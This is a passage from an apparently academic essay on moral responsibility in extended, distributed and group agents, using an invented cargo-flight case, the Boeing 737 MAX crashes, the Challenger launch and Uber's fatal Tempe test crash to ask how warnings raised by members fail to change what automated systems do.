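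Heersmink denies that a distributed system has to be an agent. He counts Otto and his notebook as an extended agent because Otto is in charge and uses the notebook to carry out his own intentions. In a large laboratory, researchers and instruments produce results together, but there may be no central agent whose intentions they carry out. Heersmink does not count such a laboratory as an agent. Tomczyk (2023), in *The Locus of Agency in Extended Cognitive Systems*, is more cautious even about cases like Otto's, and argues that accepting extended minds does not require accepting extended agents.

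Even where there is an extended agent, Heersmink holds only the person at its centre responsible. Hanson had pointed out that suspending a reckless driver's licence breaks up the combination of driver and car, and had suggested that the court is punishing the combination. Heersmink answers that only the driver minds. Collins allows a company to feel remorse through one of its directors. A director can think from the company's point of view, which may differ from her own. A driver and a car have only the driver's point of view, so the combination can't feel its punishment through the driver in the same way.

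Heersmink also describes a navy ship whose crew steer by taking sightings of the shore. A sailor fails to calibrate his instrument and gives the navigator a wrong distance, and the ship hits a rock and sinks. The sailor, the navigator and the captain may share responsibility, depending on the navy's rules. If the instrument had malfunctioned instead, Heersmink would hold none of them responsible, because the accident was beyond human control. This overlooks that someone built the instrument and someone may have had the job of servicing it. Heersmink is more willing to look beyond the users in the case of Apple Maps, which in 2012 directed drivers onto an airport taxiway in Alaska and off the highway into a national park in Australia. Heersmink thinks that Apple was right to remove the executive in charge, and that a driver who follows such directions is also partly accountable.

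### A person with a device, or a person and a device

Modern software makes it harder to tell whether a person is using a tool or working with another agent. Telakivi, Kokkonen and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Extended Moral Agency?*, discuss "AI-extenders", AI devices that carry out part of their user's thinking. They distinguish an extended agent (A[E]), in which the extender E has no autonomy of its own and becomes part of the agent A, from a collective agent (A+E), in which A and E are two agents acting together. A program that suggests replies to a professor's email could be an extender. The AI agent in Baum and colleagues' example, which declines meetings without asking the head of the research group, is too independent to be one. But the AI agent and the head may not be a collective agent either, because they may have no way of forming judgments together.

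An extender can make someone responsible who was not responsible before. Telakivi and colleagues imagine a user, Riku, who cannot read other people's emotions and so often upsets them without noticing. He starts wearing a helmet that detects emotions from faces and voices, and learns to take account of its readings. Others can now hold him responsible in situations where he used to have an excuse. Another imagined user, Jari, buys a device to improve his memory, but it sometimes gives him vivid images of events that never happened. He comes to base his moral decisions on false memories and is no longer fully capable of moral deliberation.

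Telakivi and colleagues are inclined to count Riku's helmet as part of the agent but not Jari's memory device. They count something as part of a moral agent if it gives the agent the capacities that moral agency requires, and Jari's device takes those capacities away. But if the device worked on Monday and misfired on Tuesday, this test would make it part of him on Monday and an outside interference on Tuesday. They accept that we have to decide case by case. But then we need to know whether the device has helped or harmed Jari's moral judgment before we can say whether it is part of him, so calling it part of him cannot settle whether he is responsible.

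### One landing on three accounts

Suppose Lena flies freight for a small airline, alone except for a flight computer that calculates the landing speed from the aircraft's weight and holds the aircraft at that speed. One evening, the loaders add a tonne of late cargo and report it to the airline's office. The office doesn't enter late cargo until overnight, because the managers decided not to pay for an evening clerk. The computer therefore uses a weight of four tonnes when the aircraft weighs five. Safe landing speed rises with the square root of weight, so the aircraft should land at about 89 knots, but the computer holds it at 80. The aircraft drops in a gust just before the runway and injures a mechanic on the ground.

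| | Who lands the aircraft? | Whose reasons count? | Who can be blamed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extended mind | Lena, with the computer as part of how she thinks | Lena's | Lena, if she should have checked the weight |
| Distributed cognition | Lena, the loaders, the office staff and their instruments, between them | Those of all the people involved | For Heersmink, only people; for Hanson, people and machines as a whole |
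| Group agent | The airline, acting through Lena | The airline's, and those of members who act for it | The airline, and any member at fault |

If the computer is part of Lena's mind, she has a false belief about the weight, just as Otto would have had one about the museum if he had written down the wrong street. That does not make her blameworthy, just as the doctors were not to blame for their false beliefs about ulcers. She would be to blame if she had watched the loaders add the cargo and not checked the figure. It is also doubtful that the weight is part of her mind, since the office supplied it and she may never have thought about it. Counting everything in the computer as part of her mind would make it easy to mistake the office's error for hers, which would make her what Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

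Hutchins's approach is more useful to an investigator because it shows what the airline needs to fix. The report of the extra tonne went from the loaders to the office and stopped there. The MD-80's crew could compare two dials, a page and a weight display, but Lena's cockpit has no second pilot and takes its only weight figure from the office. To assign blame, Heersmink would ask what Lena, the loaders and the managers each did. Hanson could blame the whole system, but would have to say how far it extends. If it is just Lena and her computer, grounding the aircraft would separate them, but the office could go on entering late cargo overnight for every other flight.

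On the group-agent view, the managers' decision about the clerk matters most. If they had the authority to make it for the airline, and someone could have told them that late cargo makes landings dangerous, the airline had a chance to judge the risk and act on it. Both the airline and the managers may then be to blame. Lena carried out the airline's business, but she is to blame only if she had some reason to doubt the weight. This account depends on there being an airline. If Lena owned the aircraft and bought the computer from one firm and the loading and paperwork from two others, there might be no group agent to blame, even though the report of the extra tonne would still have been left in an office without being entered.

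## The Boeing 737 MAX

Lena's landing is invented, but two new Boeing 737 MAXs crashed in October 2018 and March 2019 after their computers acted on false readings, killing all 346 people on board. Boeing engineers had asked about some of the faults years earlier, so the case looks like member-only responsiveness. How well it fits depends on what those engineers had seen and what happened to their questions.

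Much of the evidence comes from *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote after an 18-month investigation that drew on about 600,000 pages of records. The report severely criticizes both Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft as safe. According to Claims Journal's *Boeing, FAA Failures To Blame For 737 Max Crashes* (2020), Boeing replied that it had learned hard lessons from its mistakes. However, it denies having hidden the software from the FAA.

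### How MCAS worked

In 2011 Boeing faced competition from Airbus's new, more fuel-efficient A320neo. Boeing believed it had no time to design a new aircraft, so it put larger engines on the 737, a model from the 1960s. The 737 sits close to the ground, so the new engines had to be mounted further forward and higher up. This changed how the aircraft handled at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If the angle gets too large, the wings lose lift and the aircraft stalls. In one test manoeuvre, pilots felt the control column slacken as they pulled it back, although FAA rules required a smooth response.

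Boeing considered adding small metal vanes to the wings, but they did not solve the problem. It then turned to software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS, which worked in three steps:

1. A sensor on the side of the aircraft measured the angle of attack.
2. If the angle was too high, MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer, a movable surface at the tail, to push the nose down.
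3. If the sensor went on showing a high angle, MCAS could push the nose down again.

The aircraft had a sensor on each side, but MCAS used only one per flight, alternating between left and right. If that sensor wrongly showed a high angle, MCAS could keep pushing the nose down until the pilots cut off power to the stabilizer's motor.

Boeing originally restricted MCAS to high speeds and to 0.6 degrees of stabilizer movement. Then test pilots found that the aircraft handled badly near a stall at low speed, so Boeing decided to extend MCAS to low speeds and let it move the stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees. Keith Leverkuhn, who ran the MAX programme, and Michael Teal, its chief project engineer, approved this redesign on 30 March 2016.

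A few hours later, Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737, asked the FAA to let Boeing remove MCAS from the flight crew's manual. He wrote that it operated only far outside normal flight. The FAA official who agreed did not know about the redesign, and the House committee could not establish whether Forkner did. Boeing says it repeatedly told the FAA about MCAS and described it as new. Forkner and a colleague had also described it to Southwest Airlines staff in 2014. But most MAX pilots did not know MCAS existed until after the first crash.

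### The two crashes

On 28 October 2018, a mechanic in Denpasar, Indonesia, fitted a refurbished sensor to the left side of a Lion Air 737 MAX. Nobody noticed that it was wrongly calibrated. On the next flight, to Jakarta, MCAS pushed the nose down while the pilots struggled to hold it up. A third pilot, travelling in the cockpit's spare seat, recognized what was happening and told them to use two switches that cut power to the stabilizer's motor. They landed safely. The captain recorded several warnings in the maintenance log but did not mention the switches.

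The next day, a new crew flew the same aircraft out of Jakarta as Lion Air flight 610. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. The crew did not know that switching off the motor had worked the day before.

On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 left Addis Ababa for Nairobi in a MAX with no known faults. Its left sensor began giving false readings soon after take-off, and MCAS activated four times. The aircraft crashed six minutes into the flight, killing all 157 people on board. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after China, the European Union and Canada had done so.

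Boeing had assumed that pilots would treat an unwanted activation of MCAS as a "runaway stabilizer", a fault they train for, and would respond within about four seconds. But a faulty sensor also set off alarms, including a shaking control column and warnings about speed and altitude. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing had not tested how pilots would react to all of these at once. The pilots also had little time to work out what was wrong. In a simulator, Indonesian investigators found that the control column became too heavy to move after two activations that the pilot did not counter.

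### What people at Boeing noticed

By 1 November 2012, Boeing had evidence that some pilots might react slowly to a runaway stabilizer. In simulator tests, one of its pilots dealt with the problem in about four seconds, with help from a colleague. Another took more than ten and found the result "catastrophic", a term the FAA uses for failures likely to kill several people. An engineer emailed two test pilots to ask whether pilots who knew about MCAS would react quickly enough. If not, he suggested, Boeing might have to raise its rating of the danger from "hazardous" to "catastrophic". Boeing kept the lower rating and did not redesign MCAS to allow for slow reactions. Two pilots are too few to show how common slow reactions are, but the tests did show that Boeing could not assume every pilot would react within four seconds.

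Boeing staff repeated the finding in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018. The committee found no evidence that anyone told the FAA, and Boeing said no rule required it to. Teal and Leverkuhn, who had approved the more powerful MCAS, told investigators they had not known about the ten-second result.

In February 2013, an engineer suggested fitting the MAX with synthetic airspeed, a computer-calculated speed that pilots can compare with the measured one. Boeing's 787 already had it. Managers rejected the request because of the cost, and because the change might have led the FAA to require simulator training. The MAX went into service without it. It is unclear whether synthetic airspeed would have prevented either crash, since MCAS was responding to a false angle of attack, not a false speed.

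On 17 December 2015, another engineer asked colleagues whether a single sensor failure could make MCAS malfunction, or whether something checked the readings. They dismissed the concern, and Boeing kept the single-sensor design.

The question came up again after a flight on 13 June 2016, when a test pilot found that MCAS was undoing his attempts to adjust the stabilizer. The engineer who had asked about the single sensor saw in the flight data that MCAS was making the aircraft oscillate, and recommended looking into it. He also asked what would happen if the sensor gave a false reading. A colleague wrongly answered that MCAS would shut down immediately. Another engineer asked whether repeated activation was a safety issue. A colleague thought it was not, except that a pilot might fight MCAS and gradually end up with the stabilizer badly out of position.

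At a review on 22 June, participants agreed to raise the angle at which MCAS would activate so that the test pilot's problem would not recur. They decided against a redesign to deal with false readings because they expected MCAS to have a small effect compared with the other systems that would also react to the fault. Boeing later explained that its experts had expected crews to manage with familiar procedures.

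In August 2017, when the MAX was already carrying passengers, Boeing told its software supplier that the "AOA Disagree" alert was not working on most of the fleet. The alert was supposed to tell pilots when the two sensors gave very different readings, but Boeing's software had tied it to an optional display that most airlines had not bought. Boeing put off the repair until 2020 and prepared a notice for airlines but never sent it. A year later, it gave Lion Air a manual that described the alert as if it worked. Boeing has said that the missing alert did not make the aircraft less safe, but a working alert could have drawn attention to the bad sensor on the flight before the first crash.

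The last warning came from Ed Pierson, a senior supervisor at Boeing's 737 plant in Renton, Washington. On 9 June 2018, he emailed Scott Campbell, the general manager for the 737, to say that schedule pressure was harming quality and that he would hesitate to put his own family on a Boeing aircraft. The two met five weeks later, and Pierson said that the military would stop production over such problems. By Pierson's account, Campbell replied that the military was not a profit-making organization. Boeing kept increasing production. Pierson's warning concerned how workers built the aircraft, not the design of MCAS, so the crashes do not prove that he was right about the factory.

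### Inspectors on Boeing's payroll

The engineer who asked about the single sensor was also supposed to represent the FAA. The agency delegates much of its certification work to employees of the manufacturer, called authorized representatives. When they check an aircraft for the FAA, they are supposed to put the agency's interests ahead of Boeing's.

By November 2016, the FAA had delegated 79 of the MAX's 91 certification plans to Boeing. It initially kept the right to approve two safety analyses that dealt with MCAS, but delegated one approval in December 2016 and the other in January 2017. It certified the aircraft on 8 March 2017.

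This arrangement could have given the engineer a second way to raise his concerns. In his role at Boeing, he responded to a possible danger by asking about it and pressing for more work. But he did not tell the FAA, and the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure says no specific rule required him to. At least four representatives also knew about the ten-second reaction time, and investigators found no evidence that any of them reported it to the FAA.

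A representative also approved a 2013 plan for describing MCAS. A group of employees had worried that presenting it as a new function might lead to more certification work and pilot training, so they decided to call it MCAS inside Boeing but describe it to outsiders as an addition to an existing system called speed trim. The committee accepts that this description was technically correct, and Boeing points out that it continued to use the name MCAS. But an international panel of regulators later found that information about MCAS had reached the FAA in fragments, through groups that had little contact with each other. FAA specialists may therefore have heard of MCAS without understanding how powerful it was.

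In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 per cent of the representatives who responded perceived "undue pressure", and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. These figures are troubling, but they do not show how often pressure changed a decision or why any particular person kept quiet.

The FAA had similar problems. In a draft survey from February 2020, 49 per cent of the staff who responded did not expect the agency to address safety concerns, and 34 per cent named fear of retribution as one reason employees did not report them. FAA managers also sometimes overruled their own specialists, so a concern that reached the agency could still fail to change the aircraft. In February 2019, the specialists rejected Boeing's plan to build the 787's wings without copper foil, which protects against lightning. Boeing appealed, and managers reversed the decision a week later.

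### Where the warnings stopped

The warnings stopped at different points, so no single repair to Boeing's reporting system would have saved them all.

| Concern | How far it got | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| Slow reactions | Test pilots, engineers and at least four FAA representatives | Boeing kept the lower danger rating and did not tell the FAA |
| Synthetic airspeed | Boeing managers | They rejected it because of cost and training |
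| Single sensor | The engineer's colleagues | They dismissed the concern |
| Repeated activation | A review by engineers and pilots | They misjudged what would happen in the cockpit |
| Broken alert | Boeing specialists and the software supplier | Boeing postponed the repair and did not send the notice to airlines |
| Factory conditions | The general manager for the 737 | Boeing kept increasing production |

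The factory warning and the request for synthetic airspeed reached people with the authority to act on them. In those cases, the failure came after someone had passed the reason on. With the broken alert, Boeing knew about the fault but failed to tell the airlines.

The questions about MCAS are harder to classify. When the engineer asked what would happen if a sensor failed, his colleague gave a wrong answer. A model in which each person either passes on a warning or stays silent is therefore too simple to describe what happened, because people can also receive a warning and mistakenly conclude that it is harmless.

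Two of the questions were also more important together, because the engineer who asked about the sensor in 2015 needed the answer to the 2012 question about how quickly pilots would react. Under FAA guidance, the failure of one part should not be able to cause a catastrophe. If Boeing had accepted in 2012 that slow reactions made an unwanted activation catastrophic, a design that relied on one sensor would have been hard to justify. But Boeing kept the lower rating, so its own assessment did not require a second sensor.

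Removing MCAS from the manual made the problem worse. In 2012, the engineer had asked whether pilots with training or knowledge of the system would react in time. By the time the MAX entered service, most of its pilots did not know about MCAS. If Forkner did not know about the redesign, he could have believed that pilots did not need to know about MCAS, while others at Boeing were still relying on them to deal with it.

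Not everyone at Boeing saw the danger. The colleague who said that MCAS would shut down apparently believed it, and the participants in the review did not foresee that repeated activation would overwhelm a crew. Boeing later told the FAA that its engineers and test pilots had considered repeated activation no worse than a single one. Teal, who approved the redesign as an enactor, said he did not know that MCAS relied on one sensor or could activate repeatedly. No engineers reported directly to him, or as he put it, "none of them worked for me but all of them worked for me".

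Even the engineer who asked the best questions about whether the system was vulnerable did not clearly foresee the crashes. The full danger came from the combination of a false reading, a powerful MCAS that could act repeatedly, a cockpit full of alarms, and pilots who knew nothing about the software. There is no good evidence that anyone at Boeing put all of this together before the first crash. The engineers resemble the three people at the reactor in this respect, but the engineers had years to compare what they knew.

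Hindsight also affects which emails seem important. Investigators searched a huge collection of records for questions about faults they already knew had contributed to two crashes. Engineers must also have asked many questions about dangers that turned out not to exist. To judge whether Boeing handled warnings badly in general, we would have to know how often it dismissed those questions too, and how often it acted on a concern and prevented an accident.

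The MAX is therefore a mixed case. It comes close to member-only responsiveness on particular concerns, such as the reaction time, because someone recognized a reason for caution and raised it, but the design did not change. Neither Boeing nor any of its members seems to have responded in time to the danger as a whole.

### Was Boeing responding to other reasons?

One could object that Boeing responded very well to reasons, though they were reasons about cost, the schedule and the aim of avoiding simulator training for pilots.

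Boeing wanted pilots of the previous 737 to be able to switch to the MAX without simulator training, which Teal called a "design objective". Under a December 2011 contract with Southwest, Boeing had to cut the price of each MAX it delivered to the airline by at least $1 million if the FAA required such training. Southwest had 200 aircraft on firm order and an option to buy 191 more, so the clause could have cost Boeing from $200 million to almost $400 million.

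Schedule and cost also affected day-to-day work. The programme's leaders kept a countdown clock in their conference room. In 2012, Boeing cut 2,000 hours from retesting the aircraft's electronics. When Teal learned in 2013 that MCAS might affect pilot training, he listed it among the programme's open risks. The committee found that he later received restricted Boeing stock for keeping the programme on schedule.

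To test the objection, we would need to know how Boeing would have designed MCAS under different commercial pressures. The closest thing to an experiment is the KC-46, a refuelling tanker that Boeing built for the US Air Force. It also had MCAS, but with important differences:

| | KC-46 tanker | 737 MAX before the crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors feeding MCAS | At least two | One at a time |
| Movement | Once per activation | Repeated |
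| How pilots could stop it | Pull back on the stick | Follow the runaway stabilizer procedure |

The comparison shows that Boeing could build a version with better safeguards. But the tanker was a different aircraft with a different customer and purpose, so the comparison does not show that money explains the difference.

Anyone who makes this objection also has to explain why Boeing made MCAS more powerful in 2016. Test pilots had found that the aircraft handled poorly near a stall, and senior managers approved the change. Boeing was responding to a safety reason, although the change made the software more dangerous when a sensor failed. It may have responded partly because the FAA would not certify the aircraft unless it behaved properly near a stall. Participants in the June review likewise agreed to a small change that would make certification flights easier, but not to a redesign to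 address false readings.

Boeing is better described as responding to dangers that threatened certification and to costs it could foresee. It responded much less to dangers it had rated too low to require a change. It was also not especially good at protecting its long-term profits. By January 2020, Boeing had estimated the cost of the crashes at $19 billion, nearly fifty times the largest discount it would have owed Southwest at $1 million per aircraft.

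Boeing later redesigned MCAS to use both sensors and to not activate repeatedly, and it recommended simulator training for all MAX pilots. By then, both safety and profit gave Boeing reason to make these changes, because it could not sell an aircraft that regulators would not allow to fly. We therefore cannot tell from the changes which reason moved the company.

A system can respond to profit without responding to safety, just as the AI agent could manage a calendar well and still neglect the students. But the objection matters for blame. The cable car could not respond to its attendants, whereas people with authority at Boeing received some of the warnings and chose to do something else. Their failure looks more like a decision about which reasons should count than an inability to respond.

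### In court

The Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to commit fraud in January 2021, and Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion under a deal that deferred prosecution. Storrs-Fox cites the case to support the view that Boeing, as a group agent, is plausibly culpable for deceiving the FAA. This is a narrower claim than that Boeing is to blame for the crashes. A company could deceive its regulator about an aircraft that never crashed, or build a dangerous one without deceiving anyone.

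Prosecutors also charged Forkner with fraud, and a federal jury in Texas acquitted him in March 2022. The verdict fits the uncertainty about what he knew when he wrote to the FAA. It does not show that Boeing was innocent, because a company can mislead a regulator through an employee who believes what he writes, if others in the company know it is false and do not correct it.

In 2024, the Justice Department concluded that Boeing had broken the earlier agreement. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but the judge rejected the terms. The government then asked to drop the criminal case, and in November 2025 the judge dismissed it without a trial, despite disagreeing with the request (Wicho, 2025, *Boeing se libra, probablemente para siempre, del juicio*).

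Families have also sued for damages. In 2026, a federal jury in Illinois awarded $29 million to the family of a United Nations engineer who died on the Ethiopian flight, according to Law360's *Ill. Jury Awards UN Worker's Family $29M For Boeing Crash*. The award compensates the family for its loss and does not measure how much blame the company deserves.

Shareholders have had less success against Boeing's leaders. Law360's *Boeing Beats Suit Over Board's 737 Max Safety Oversight* reported that a Delaware court dismissed a suit in which shareholders tried to make the company's past and present leaders answer for failures in safety and production. The suit concerned problems that led to a panel blowing out of an Alaska Airlines MAX in January 2024, so its dismissal does not settle who was to blame for the two crashes.

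## Other organizations where warnings did not change the outcome

Nobody at Boeing seems to have understood the full danger before the first 737 MAX crash. In January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, came much closer. The evening before the shuttle *Challenger* launched, they warned that cold weather might stop a rubber seal from working. NASA went ahead the next morning anyway. A joint in the right-hand booster leaked hot gas, the shuttle broke apart, and all seven people on board died.

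### The night before the launch

Each booster was a stack of steel sections, with two rubber O-rings sealing each joint. When the booster ignited, the pressure opened the joints slightly, and the rings had to move into the gap within a fraction of a second. Cold rubber is stiffer and moves more slowly. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, compared sealing a joint with a cold ring to pushing a brick into a crack instead of a sponge.

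The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* reconstructs the evening before the launch from testimony. The forecast for the launch was 26°F (−3°C). In a telephone conference with NASA, Thiokol's engineers said that the coldest O-rings on any earlier flight had been at 53°F (12°C). On that flight, hot gas had got past the first ring in two places and turned the grease behind the ring jet black. The engineers recommended against launching with O-rings colder than 53°F.

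Someone objected that gas had also leaked past an O-ring on a flight at 75°F. Boisjoly answered that the cold flight had looked much worse, but he had no figures for how the risk changed with temperature. George Hardy, of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, said the recommendation appalled him, though he would not launch against Thiokol's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project at Marshall, objected to creating a new launch rule on the eve of a launch. He said the shuttle might not fly until April under such a rule.

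Thiokol asked for five minutes to confer in private and took about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague argued against the launch until they saw that nobody was listening. A senior manager then told Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund and three other managers decided to recommend launching. Normally, Thiokol had to show that the booster would work, but Lund later testified that this time they had been trying to prove it would fail, and could not.

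The officials who made the final decision never heard about the argument. Late that night, Mulloy called Arnold Aldrich, who managed the shuttle programme, to say that NASA might lose the boosters' parachutes in rough seas. He did not mention the O-rings, because he thought the people at his own level had settled the matter. The launch director, Gene Thomas, testified that he would have stopped the launch if he had known about the 53-degree limit.

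Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers. Marshall's managers had heard the engineers' objections during the telephone conference but did not tell Aldrich or Thomas about them.

### How damage became normal

The sociologist Diane Vaughan, in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), attributes the decision to launch to a process in the preceding years that she calls the "normalization of deviance". People who work together find that something departs from what they expected, decide that it is acceptable, and use that decision as the starting point for the next one. Each step seems reasonable, and nobody has to break a rule.

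The history of the O-rings fits this description. According to the Rogers Commission, neither NASA nor Thiokol originally expected hot gas to touch the rings. After it burned one on the shuttle's second flight, in 1981, they kept flying and later calculated how much damage a ring could take. In August 1985, they told NASA headquarters that the seals were a critical problem but that it was safe to fly. Mulloy waived a formal launch restriction for six flights in a row. In December, at Marshall's request, Thiokol asked to close the problem in NASA's tracking system, although its engineers had not solved it. The system then listed it as closed, which Mulloy called an error. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, compared this to Russian roulette, since each safe flight made people think that the next was less risky.

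Vaughan concluded that managers had followed NASA's rules and believed the shuttle was safe, though she had expected to find that they broke rules to protect the schedule. The commission put more weight on what managers did. It found that Thiokol's management reversed its position at Marshall's urging, against its engineers' views, "to accommodate a major customer". It also criticized Marshall's managers for trying to resolve serious problems internally instead of reporting them.

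The dispute is largely about what the managers believed. Boisjoly's testimony partly supports Vaughan, because he said he had been comfortable with flying as long as conditions stayed within past experience. Like the managers, the engineers had got used to damaged rings. Hardy's refusal to overrule Thiokol also makes it harder to believe that the managers were determined to launch whatever the risk.

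Vaughan's account explains the change in the burden of proof less well. If burned rings had become normal, that would explain why they no longer alarmed anyone, but not why managers suddenly wanted proof that a launch would be dangerous. Vaughan replies that people at NASA expected engineering arguments to include numbers, and Boisjoly had mainly observations. This explains why his argument seemed weak, but the weakness of his argument didn't show that the launch was safe. The managers could have sincerely believed that it was safe and still have been at fault for accepting so little evidence.

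### A test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the official accident report, sets out what the software did:

| Seconds before impact | What the software did |
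|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detected Herzberg and classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switched several times between "other" and "vehicle" |
| 2.6 | Classified her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 | Classified her as "other" and planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Classified her as a bicycle in the car's path, recognized an emergency and held back the brakes |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alarm and planned to slow down gradually |

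Whenever the software changed its classification of her, it disregarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was steadily crossing the road. Its designers had also not programmed it to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

Uber had programmed the one-second delay in braking because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could prevent a collision altogether. The car was about 22 metres from Herzberg and travelling at 43 mph when the software detected the emergency. It needed about 27 metres to stop at the hardest braking Uber allowed, and about 21 at the hardest the car was capable of, not counting the moment that brakes take to build up force. Uber had also switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other.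 In Volvo's simulations with its system on, the car avoided the collision in 17 out of 20 variations and hit Herzberg at under 10 mph in the other three.

Uber relied on the operator behind the wheel, Rafaela Vasquez, to handle emergencies. The NTSB found that her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving, including most of the last six seconds. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start reacting and could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

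Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to record events on a laptop. It then gave both jobs to one person, with a tablet that made recording easier, so that it could run more cars. A second person might not have seen Herzberg, but would have had a good chance of noticing that the driver was watching television.

Uber manager Robbie Miller emailed executives and lawyers on 13 March, five days before the crash, according to SiliconANGLE's *Email reveals Uber execs were aware of safety issues before fatal crash* (2018). He wrote that a car had been damaged nearly every other day in February and that backup drivers lacked proper training. Leftlane News' *Uber manager warned top brass of safety problems days before fatal accident* (2018) reported that he proposed returning a co-driver to each car.

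Miller's figure is hard to compare with Uber's records because he may have counted minor damage, or damage to cars that people were driving. The records list 37 other crashes and incidents in autonomous mode over about eighteen months, and in 33 of them another vehicle hit Uber's car. Five days was little time to reorganize a test programme, so the email does not prove that Uber had decided to ignore him.

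Uber had other evidence that its operators were not always watching the road. It rarely checked the cameras that faced them, but between April 2017 and February 2018 it caught 18 operators breaking its ban on phones. It dismissed nine of them and retrained the other nine.

### The operator and the company

The NTSB investigates causes without assigning blame. It named the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the crash and Uber's inadequate safety culture as the source of several contributing factors. It also listed Arizona's weak oversight of testing and Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk after taking methamphetamine.

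The legal results were more one-sided. In March 2019, an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable but did not explain why (Jones Day, 2019). Uber had settled with Herzberg's family soon after the crash (Fortune, 2019). Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in July 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation (Billeaud and Snow, 2023). Vasquez looks like one of Elish's moral crumple zones, except that she had more control over what happened than the term suggests.

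| | *Challenger* | Tempe |
|---|---|---|
| Who saw the reason? | Thiokol's engineers saw the danger from cold | Miller saw that supervision was poor; nobody in the car saw Herzberg in time |
| Which link failed? | Thiokol's managers rejected the warning, and NASA's top officials never heard it | The software misjudged her path, the operator was not watching, and Uber had removed the second person |
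| Could the automated part have received the reason? | People made the decision, but a temperature limit in the launch rules could have stopped them | Yes: the operator could have braked, and Uber later programmed the software to expect people to cross anywhere |
| Who was blamed? | Managers at Thiokol and Marshall, by the commission | The operator, in criminal court; the NTSB also criticized Uber |

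*Challenger* is close to member-only responsiveness, since the engineers recognized the danger, did what they could and failed to change the outcome. Tempe is a mixed case. Neither the operator nor the system responded in time to Herzberg's presence in the road. But people at Uber had long known that pedestrians cross outside crosswalks, and the company used motorized dummies to train operators for this, while its software still did not account for it. Miller responded to the need for better supervision, but the company had not yet changed anything.

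The fault in Tempe therefore lay with an individual as well as the system. Unlike the attendants who pressed their buttons in the cable car, Vasquez had working controls and did not use them. The NTSB calls her distraction a typical effect of "automation complacency", the tendency to stop checking a machine that rarely fails. She had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode, so some loss of attention was predictable. But complacency explains a wandering mind better than it explains a television show that ran for the whole trip on a phone she could have put away.

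The case also does not fit the description of a bad individual in a good system. Uber made the operator the main protection against a danger that its software handled badly, removed her colleague and rarely checked whether she was watching the road. It had already dismissed other operators for using their phones, so it had reason to expect conduct like hers. A system can be badly designed because it depends on people to behave better than its managers have reason to expect. In such a case, finding an operator at fault does not rule out fault in the organization.

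### The accidents that did not happen

The O-ring data contain a warning for anyone who learns about organizations from disasters. On the eve of the *Challenger* launch, managers compared the temperatures of the flights on which rings had suffered heat damage. These ranged from 53°F to 75°F with no obvious pattern. But they left out the flights without damage. The Rogers Commission put them back in:

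| Temperature of the joints | Flights | Flights with heat damage |
|---|---|---|
| 63°F or below | 4 | 4 |
| 66°F or above | 20 | 3 |

If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage would have been about 1 in 300. Neither NASA nor Thiokol had done this analysis, so the engineers made a weaker argument than they could have.

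Studying only accidents repeats the managers' mistake, because it leaves out the warnings that organizations acted on. This applies to *Challenger* and Tempe as well as to the emails at Boeing. Uber's cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times, and operators said they routinely met people crossing away from crosswalks, but the NTSB does not say how often an operator braked in time. Thiokol had never before advised against a launch, according to Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, so there is no record of how NASA usually treated such advice.

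Some warnings seem to have worked, even at NASA that week. On 27 January, officials called off an earlier attempt to launch *Challenger* because of high crosswinds. Mulloy's message about the rough seas also reached Aldrich within hours. NASA's written launch criteria covered weather in the booster recovery area but set no limit on joint temperature. Warnings may have reached decision-makers more easily when they concerned something the criteria already covered, though two examples are too few to prove it.

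## Channels through which members can change what an automated system does

The night before *Challenger* launched, news of rough seas reached the manager of the shuttle programme, but news of the O-ring dispute did not. Whether a warning gets through depends partly on the channels an organization has built. A channel lets a member's response to a reason change what the system does, and it has four links:

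1. Someone can notice the problem.
2. She can report it to people who will understand it.
3. Someone with authority decides what to do.
4. The machine's behaviour changes in time to prevent the harm.

If someone notices and reports a danger but a later link fails, the result is member-only responsiveness.

### An alarm that stays silent

Suppose a hospital has software that reads test results and pages a nurse when a patient may have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. One sign of sepsis is a high level of lactate in the blood. The laboratory buys an analyser that reports lactate in different units, so the numbers are a ninth of what they were. The software treats them as normal, and each week it misses three patients it would previously have caught.

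The fault is hard to notice because nothing signals that an alarm is missing. Nurses may also be used to an unreliable alarm. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, checked a commercial sepsis program against 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. The program raised an alert in 18 per cent of stays but missed 67 per cent of the patients who had sepsis.

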